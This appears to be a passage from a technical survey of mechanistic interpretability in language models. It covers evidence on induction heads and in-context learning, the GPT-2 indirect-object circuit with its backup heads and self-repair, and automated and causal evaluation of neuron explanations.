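Şahin and colleagues tested whether induction heads explain in-context learning by training a 1-billion-parameter model with little reward for copying. Their method, Hapax, ignores the loss at any token that completes a previously seen pair. If "Harry Potter" has already occurred, the loss on "Potter" after a later "Harry" doesn't count. They compared this model with an ordinary one trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens.

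The Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and its scores never jumped abruptly. Having fewer tokens to learn from does not explain the difference. After 5,000 steps, a model trained with the same number of ignored tokens, but chosen at random, copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

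Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 few-shot tasks that require new answers, such as naming capitals or translating words. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one may appear in the examples by chance. The researchers therefore also ran a version that excluded examples with the same answer as the question.

| Test | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
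| All 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, correct answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, standard prompts | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, correct answer excluded from examples | 4.7% | 18.1% |

On standard prompts, the two models' overall scores are close. The Hapax model scores higher when answers are excluded from the examples, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it learned the tasks better. When a token recurs in Hapax training, the loss leaves out the next token if it also followed an earlier occurrence. This rewards the model for avoiding copies, which helps when the correct answer is never in the examples. Consistent with this, six of the ten Hapax heads with the highest induction scores made the copied token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

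In the sentence-level results, the ordinary model did well when it could reuse an answer from the examples and almost always failed when it could not. Few-shot accuracy can therefore reflect copying as well as learning the task, and an average over many tasks can hide a large effect of copying on a few of them.

When the correct answer was excluded, both models began to solve the tasks at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads still developed under Hapax and still mattered for these tasks. Few-shot learning therefore doesn't require the sudden formation of many strong induction heads, at least at this size. A run with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. But Hapax reduced copying without eliminating it, so weaker induction heads might still have helped. The models also did poorly on some of the tasks, and their translation accuracy was only 4–6%.

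Some matching may persist because previous-token heads have other uses, such as assembling split words. Şahin and colleagues copied the output of a layer with such heads from a partly trained model into an untrained one. This raised the highest induction score among the later heads, which were still random, from 0.076 to 0.122. Part of the matching pattern can therefore arise without training the later heads.

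Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage copying by adding sequences of 20 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, to the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Other versions used reversed copies or a mixture. The added sequences became rarer as training went on, and total computation stayed the same. At the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple input-output tasks.

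Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening a mechanism doesn't make a model depend on it. This is reasonable for the smaller models. But at 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had higher early induction peaks than the model trained with exact copies, and it had 12 heads with positive copying scores rather than 6. Training with exact copies didn't produce more induction at the one size where few-shot results clearly differed, so the difference there is little evidence about whether extra induction heads would help.

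The ablations support a role for induction heads. The table shows the change in accuracy on the input-output tasks for models trained only on natural text.

| Parameters | Induction heads removed | Same number of random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% |

These results match Yin and Steinhardt's first experiment, before the exclusions. Sabry and Belz did not keep function-vector heads intact, so some of the harm may come from removing them. Their tasks also include choosing an item from a list, which a model can do by copying the answer from the prompt.

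### Tasks that depend on induction heads

Induction heads can be essential even for fairly complex patterns when the answer is in the prompt. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) uses sequences built from blocks that contain the same random tokens in different orders. For example, "c" is followed by "a" in the block "b c a" but by "b" in the block "c b a", so a model has to work out which block it is in to predict the next token.

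Setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads in later layers had learned to attend to the right earlier block, while those in earlier layers attended to any token that had followed "c".

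Saanum and colleagues also identified heads that supply the necessary context. When they removed head 4 of layer 13 (counted from 0) in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the correct block. Induction can therefore be more flexible than copying whatever followed the token last time, though every answer in this task is still a token from the prompt.

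Induction heads also matter for some few-shot tasks in larger models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* gave models lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and then a new list to reproduce. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, removing induction heads impaired performance more than removing random heads. This task is few-shot, but it depends on copying. Whether the answer is in the prompt is therefore a better predictor of the role of induction heads than whether the task is few-shot.

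Architecture and training also affect how much a model relies on induction heads. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with a grown model, which starts with a few layers and repeatedly duplicates some of them during training, and a looped model, which runs the same block of layers more than once. They repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations with exclusions. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference. When they removed larger shares of heads, losing induction heads harmed the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures.

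Growth offers a partial explanation, since duplicating layers also duplicates their heads. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in its original four layers. But Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Their results for individual token positions show that the token-loss difference can also miss harm that begins early in the text. In the ordinary model, removing 9% of heads raised the loss more when they were function-vector heads than when they were induction heads, even at late positions. That harm appeared early and then levelled off, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels much of it. The harm from removing induction heads grew with position, so the difference detects it. In the grown and looped models, it eventually exceeded the harm from removing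 function-vector heads. A large effect on the token-loss difference therefore doesn't show that induction heads matter most for predicting later tokens.

### Approximate and abstract matching

The broader hypothesis could still hold if the heads that copy tokens also handle abstract patterns through approximate matching. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B on patterns such as ABA, where the third token repeats the first. Each example used new random tokens, so finding an earlier copy of the current token would not reveal the rule.

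They used activation patching to identify "symbolic induction heads", which continue the pattern of roles without copying particular tokens. Across the model's heads, scores for symbolic induction correlated only weakly with ordinary induction scores (0.13) but strongly with function-vector scores (0.82). This suggests that mostly different heads perform abstract and literal induction, whereas in the examples Olsson and colleagues selected, the same heads did both. The weak correlation should be interpreted with some caution, however. Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on correlations across all heads because most heads score low on both measures.

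*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the link between induction heads and function vectors by intervening on Gemma 2-2B. Without examples in the prompt, the model completed ABA patterns correctly 1% of the time and ABB patterns 11%. Adding the matching function vector at layer 12 raised accuracy to 86% and 89%, while random vectors of the same size reduced it to 0.5%. With the symbolic induction heads removed, adding the vector still raised accuracy to 65% on ABA and 89% on ABB. The vector could therefore replace the heads' output completely for ABB and partly for ABA.

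Removing the heads that retrieve the chosen token from the prompt cut accuracy to 13% and 29%. The function vector supplies the rule, but the model still needs other heads to find the token that fits it.

### What the claim now amounts to

The 2022 hypothesis that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning now has a narrower scope. Ablations still support it for small attention-only models when in-context learning is measured as the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In larger models, induction heads help predict repeated text and solve tasks whose answers are in the prompt, including some that require context to choose between several earlier continuations.

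The hypothesis that induction heads explain few-shot learning in general has failed in the models tested. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, induction heads that are not also function-vector heads contribute little to average few-shot accuracy, and models can learn tasks with new answers without first developing many strong induction heads. The largest model Yin and Steinhardt tested had 7 billion parameters, so their result may not hold for much larger models.

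## Attention heads with named roles in a circuit

Researchers often name an attention head after the job it does, as with induction heads and function-vector heads. The best-known set of names comes from one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads and gave each head a role. They call these heads a circuit, a subset of a model's components that accounts for a particular behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, describes the task as the most replicated in the field.

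### How GPT-2 small chooses the name

The task is called indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The table shows how the heads in GPT-2 small do this. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from 0, so 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9.

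| Type of head | Heads | Position where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final "to" | Fetch that signal and steer later heads away from "John" |
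| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | The final "to" | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Three weaker versions of the duplicate-token and induction heads complete the 26.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change reach only one chosen destination, such as the logits or another head's query. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but have no right answer. They then tested the role of each group of heads separately. For example, they calculated what a name mover head would output if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the top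 five tokens the head promoted more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the repeated name, one for which name it is and one for where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that altered either signal, and found that the logit difference was approximately

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. Reversing only the position signal moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John".

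### How much the circuit explains

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They call this property faithfulness.

A high faithfulness score is weaker evidence than it seems. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, scored within 0.1 of the full model. It leaves out some heads that help and some that hinder, so the effects of omitting them may cancel out.

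Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, completeness. If the circuit $C$ contains everything that the model $M$ uses, removing the same heads $K$ from both should have similar effects, and the incompleteness score

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. It was small when they removed random heads or a whole type of head. But when they searched for the most damaging choice of $K$, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's normal behaviour much better than its behaviour when certain heads are missing. It also leaves the MLPs unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible.

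The account did make a correct prediction. If the model rejects whichever name it has seen twice, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

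### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in the last three layers had started raising the logit for "Mary". The researchers labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using an effect-size cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble the name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on a different set of prompts. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their normal outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, for a total loss of about 0.85. An ordinary ablation, which lets the backup heads respond, would make the name movers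 look about a third as important because it shows a loss of only 0.28.

This is an example of self-repair, in which later components offset part of the damage from an ablation. To measure it, researchers distinguish a component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the right token's logit, from the total change in that logit after its removal. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

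$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and ablation measures only 40% of the head's direct effect.

The effect also appears outside GPT-2 and in tasks that don't involve names. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. Compensation was strongest when they removed a middle layer, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

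Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial and erratic. The amount of repair for a given head varied widely from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so the model predicted better without the head. Ablation results therefore can't be corrected by a fixed rule, such as scaling them all up by the same percentage. Rushing and Nanda also mention informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, the ablations of induction heads described earlier may be less distorted than ablations of name movers.

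Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from another component taking over. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in it larger. By a rough estimate, this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. But it explains little of the backup behaviour in GPT-2. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

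Repair can also come from components that normally work against the prediction. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues saw late MLPs behave this way, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of the effect to small groups of MLP neurons, which differed between prompts.

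The negative name movers do the same in GPT-2. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports an experiment that replaced what these heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences with unrelated names. The heads went from attending mainly to "Mary" to attending to both names about equally (the difference was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10). These heads lower the logits of names the model is already predicting, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone.

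*Every Ablation Is a Dose* extends this idea to self-repair in general. It argues that components do not switch on when another fails, because their response is already present in the intact model. To test this, the researchers changed a component's signal in steps, from its normal value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral one ($\lambda = 0$) to the opposite ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the answer. A spare that switches on would contribute nothing new until some threshold. They instead found an approximately straight line,

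$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at the neutral point and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 later components tested had a slope reliably different from zero. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach fitted the line, all with negative slopes, so they contributed more as the earlier signal weakened.

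Gong and colleagues' results also suggest a gradual response, because the backup heads contributed more with each name mover removed. This is evidence against the idea that backup heads are inactive until name movers are removed. But a negative slope doesn't mean that a head opposes the right answer in the intact model, since the backup heads already had a positive direct contribution of 0.57 before any ablation.

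The label "backup" is also specific to this task. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads copy names in other text even when nothing has been removed. On the original task, the heads began copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one harmed the intact model, and this separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of only 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5. Ranking heads by how much that harm grew once the name movers were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

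### Other training stages and other models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the same circuit through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size, at about the time the models learned the task.

Individual heads did not always keep their roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance did not fall.

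Tigges and colleagues tested whether the procedure had changed too by measuring how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types of head. For the last step, for example, they divided the effect of ablating the name movers and copy-suppression heads by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the output directly. This share stayed above 70% throughout training and across model sizes. The shares for the two earlier steps, which involve the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repeat, were generally above 50%. The main steps therefore held up within the Pythia family, though other heads may account for a sizeable part of the earlier ones.

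Some details differed between models. Pythia-160M uses no duplicate-token heads, although the larger models do. Copy-suppression heads hinder GPT-2 by lowering the logit for the correct answer, "Mary", but they help the Pythia models by lowering the logit for the wrong answer, "John". By the time these heads act in Pythia, the model already strongly predicts both names, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often in the prompt.

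The evidence from a second model family is harder to interpret. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values. He ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to remove 80% of the logit difference.

| Model | Layers | Normal logit difference | Layer of the top head (from 0) | Ablations needed |
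|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.290 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.408 | 12 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.546 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.389 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1.368 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.791 | 0 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that shared keys and values concentrate a circuit into one or two heads, which would make large models easier to study. He acknowledges that the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the architecture.

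There are other reasons for doubt. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head is in layer 0, and Lad and colleagues found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model they tested. Ablating layer 0 in these two Qwen models reduced their accuracy on an unrelated test of factual recall by more than 90%, which looks more like general damage than the removal of a circuit for names. Another head from layer 0 would have been a better control than the random middle-layer head Venkatesh used. The counts may not be comparable either, because six or seven heads in the Qwen models share each set of values, so zeroing one set affects all of them.

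The experiment also measures only where ablation does damage, not whether the Qwen heads detect repeats, inhibit names, or move names. It therefore does not show whether Qwen2.5 uses the circuit found in GPT-2.

### Heads with more than one job

A name such as "name mover" describes what a head does in one kind of sentence. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out what the heads of GPT-2 small do across ordinary text. They trained one SAE for each layer on the outputs of its 12 heads, joined end to end. Each feature direction $d_i$ then splits into 12 parts, one for each head, and the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

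$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If head 3's part has length 0.6 and the other parts add up to 0.4, head 3 has a share of 60%.

They first examined 30 random active features from each layer and judged 80% interpretable on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. With only 30 features, the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 runs from about 41% to 77%, so differences between neighbouring layers mean little. The overall figure is more precise, but it rests on the researchers' own judgement. A high share of interpretable features is also only weak evidence that the features reflect something the model learned, because Heap and colleagues obtained describable features from untrained networks.

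Kissane and colleagues then inspected the ten features with the largest share for each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

They checked one case without using the SAE. Head 10.2 had features for copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8", and for completing web addresses. They built a set of examples for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both tasks. This head is also one of Wang and colleagues' eight backup name movers, so researchers have found three roles for it.

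The 90% estimate is less certain than this example, partly because it depends on what counts as one job. Copying digits and copying names could both be instances of copying, but completing web addresses is harder to fit under that description. The ten features might also miss a pattern that unites a head's behaviour, or some of them might be features the SAE learned by mistake. Even so, the assumption that each head has a single role does not hold in general, though Wang and colleagues' labels can still be accurate for the sentences they studied.

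Heads with the same name can also behave differently. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. On random tokens, head 5.5 has an induction score of about 0.7 even when only one token matches the earlier text. Head 5.1 scores below 0.3 in that case and rises above 0.7 only when two or more tokens match. In real text, Kissane and colleagues changed one token to shorten a longer match to a single token. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

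The same method helped explain the position signal in the name circuit. Wang and colleagues had expected the signal to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Kissane and colleagues found three layer 5 features that affected the answer, and the response of all three to a repeated word depends on whether the word first appeared before or after "and". This suggested that the signal distinguishes "Mary and John" from "John and Mary".

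They tested this idea by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", again without the SAE. In one test, the replacement outputs came from sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but with that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to zeroing those outputs. The other test only replaced "and" with "alongside", and the model kept 43%. The signal therefore depends heavily on the word "and", and a general description such as "detects a repeated name" omits this.

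## What individual MLP neurons respond to and do

Researchers named attention heads by studying a few of them closely, but there are too many MLP neurons to cover that way. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 307,200 (48 layers of 6,400). In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work by having GPT-4 write a description of each one.

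### Explain, simulate and score

The method has three steps, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues first ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated it most strongly, with the activation on every token, and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then received only this explanation and some other text, and predicted, or simulated, the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations $s$ and the real ones $a$:

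$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(s-\mu_s)(a-\mu_a)\right]}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_a}$$

where $\mu$ is an average and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. The score is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall exactly with the real ones, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variance explained, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%. Many neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text might not activate them at all. The main scores therefore come from five excerpts with very strong activations and five random ones.

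Bills and colleagues also devised a causal score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved, relative to the change from using the neuron's average activation:

$$1 - \frac{\text{change in predictions with simulated activations}}{\text{change in predictions with the average activation}}$$

This was expensive to compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

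OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its researchers' explanations scored poorly. It found more than 1,000 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8, but said that most of these neurons were not very interesting. According to the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, explanations captured over half the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Scores fell with depth, and they fell sharply when researchers applied the method to larger models. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147.

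Bills and colleagues then searched layer 10 for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. They started from random directions and alternated between writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of individual neurons. Because the search optimises this score, the result shows that describable directions exist in layer 10, but not that later layers use them.

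Because of a software error, the team also ran the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original, according to OpenAI's project notes, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms. In GPT-2 small, the median error in a neuron's activation was 0.009, and 99% of errors were below 0.084. Errors of this size probably don't explain the low scores.

### The best-scoring explanations

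Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a random 300 of the most successful explanations, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model list words and phrases that fitted the explanation, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron activated. They then collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation.

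Neurons activated on 64% of the inputs that fitted their explanations (precision), and only 50% of the inputs that activated them fitted the explanations (recall). For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron that was explained as responding to four-digit years activated on 1959 but not on 2003.

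The recall figure is somewhat harsh because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while a score of 0.8 was only supposed to mean that the explanation covered most of a neuron's strongest activations. The same rule makes the precision test lenient, because even a slightly positive activation counted as a success. Even so, 36% of the inputs that fit the explanation did not produce a positive activation.

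The explanations still contained information. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons. Within this group, a higher score from GPT-4 did not predict a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1), but any real relationship would be hard to detect because all 300 GPT-4 scores lay between 0.8 and 1.

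Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether the explanations identified neurons that the model uses. For example, patching location neurons from a prompt about France into "The capital of Canada is" should change the answer from "Ottawa" to "Paris". They tested explanations about numbers, verbs, times and locations, covering about 80,000 neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though explanations about numbers did better than chance.

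Huang and colleagues got much better results from the same layers when they instead chose neurons whose activations rose on the relevant words in the test prompts and stayed low on other words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure produced 80% of the effect. This method had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, but its success suggests that the explanations were a larger problem than the neurons. Even so, Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

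### Why strong activations mislead

An explanation can score perfectly and still be wrong half the time. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", so they reveal no mistake. If a fraction $p$ of ordinary excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts exposes the error is

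$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the chance is about 0.5%. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would find the error immediately.

The research group EleutherAI describes the same bias more generally: simulation scoring tends to overlook when an explanation is too broad. For example, if a unit activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" covers every activation but also many cases in which the unit is inactive.

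A neuron's strongest examples can also omit entire categories of input that it responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron in layer 1 (counted from 0) of Pythia-70M that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe". From those examples, GPT-4 would probably have labeled it a neuron for those words. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found a similar problem in vision models, where the highest activations alone did not reveal all of a neuron's roles. It instead describes a neuron by a weighted list of concepts.

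Some neurons that look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, may instead respond to a single word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested standard measures on words with more than one meaning. In about 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron, both inputs contained the same word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in both senses has a simple description, even though the senses are unrelated. The percentage would probably be lower in ordinary text, since the inputs were chosen to include words with several meanings.

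### Shared neurons early, context neurons in the middle

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* started from more than 100 known features of text, such as being in French, and looked for neurons that tracked them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The method trains a classifier that can use only $k$ neurons. If $k=1$ is enough, a single neuron tracks the feature on the test data.

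The early-layer neurons for compounds such as "social security" also respond to many unrelated phrases, but summing the activations of three of them separated "social security" from nearly everything else. For example, if each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on a few unrelated phrases, and no two neurons share an unrelated phrase, the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. The sum is then highest for "social security" even though each neuron alone responds more strongly to other phrases.

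Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at any given token, so no two are active at the same position. An idealised version of this arrangement also predicts neurons with large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless its input matches closely. The study found this pattern mainly in the first 25% of layers and took it as evidence that superposition is heaviest there. This evidence is indirect, because other kinds of computation could produce the same pattern. The sums show that later layers could recover the phrase by adding those neurons' activations, but not that they do.

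Neurons for broad contexts were easier to isolate and were mostly in the middle layers. The study found separate neurons for French, Python code and patent documents, each active almost only in that context. One neuron in layer 6 of Pythia-1B (16 layers, counted from 0) responded to the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use it. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) has since begun to trace how such neurons arise from the weights of GPT-2 small.

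Ablation supports these labels. Setting a context neuron to zero made predictions noticeably worse in its own context and barely changed them elsewhere. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000. The effect shrank roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the study's suggestion that larger models sometimes split a broad feature among several narrower neurons.

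The study doesn't claim that context neurons respond to only one thing. The French neuron also activates on French names in other languages, and many code neurons don't activate on comments. A neuron that seemed to detect scientific paper titles had an F1 score above 0.95 on the test data, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are rare enough in random text to have little effect on the score. The finding that some middle-layer neurons track a context has held up, but it hasn't been shown that they do nothing else.

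### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

If a neuron reflects something that training reliably produces, a similar neuron should appear when the model is retrained from a different random start. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained this way. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens.

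With so many candidates, some correlations will be high by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also looked for the best match among random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and calculated the excess correlation:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with an actual neuron in model $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 among actual neurons and 0.2 among mixtures, its excess is 0.6.

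"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" counts a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a cutoff the paper acknowledges has no principled basis. Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). These figures come from favourable conditions, since the copies of each model had the same architecture and training data.

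Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that detect a specific feature. The inputs to other neurons' activation functions roughly follow a bell curve. Most of the inspected universal neurons had clear interpretations, such as responding to text about medicine, a particular letter, or a comma in the previous token. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

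Gurnee and colleagues classified some neurons by their effects instead of their inputs. One neuron lowers the probability of every number from 1700 to 2050, which makes the model less likely to predict a year. Others change how much an attention head attends to the first token, which can effectively switch the head on or off. A few change how confident the model is in its prediction.

Recurrence across models is good evidence that a neuron is not an accident of one training run. Failure to recur is only weak evidence that it is, because another model could represent the same feature with several neurons, none of which would match closely on its own. The 1–5% range is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons are meaningful.

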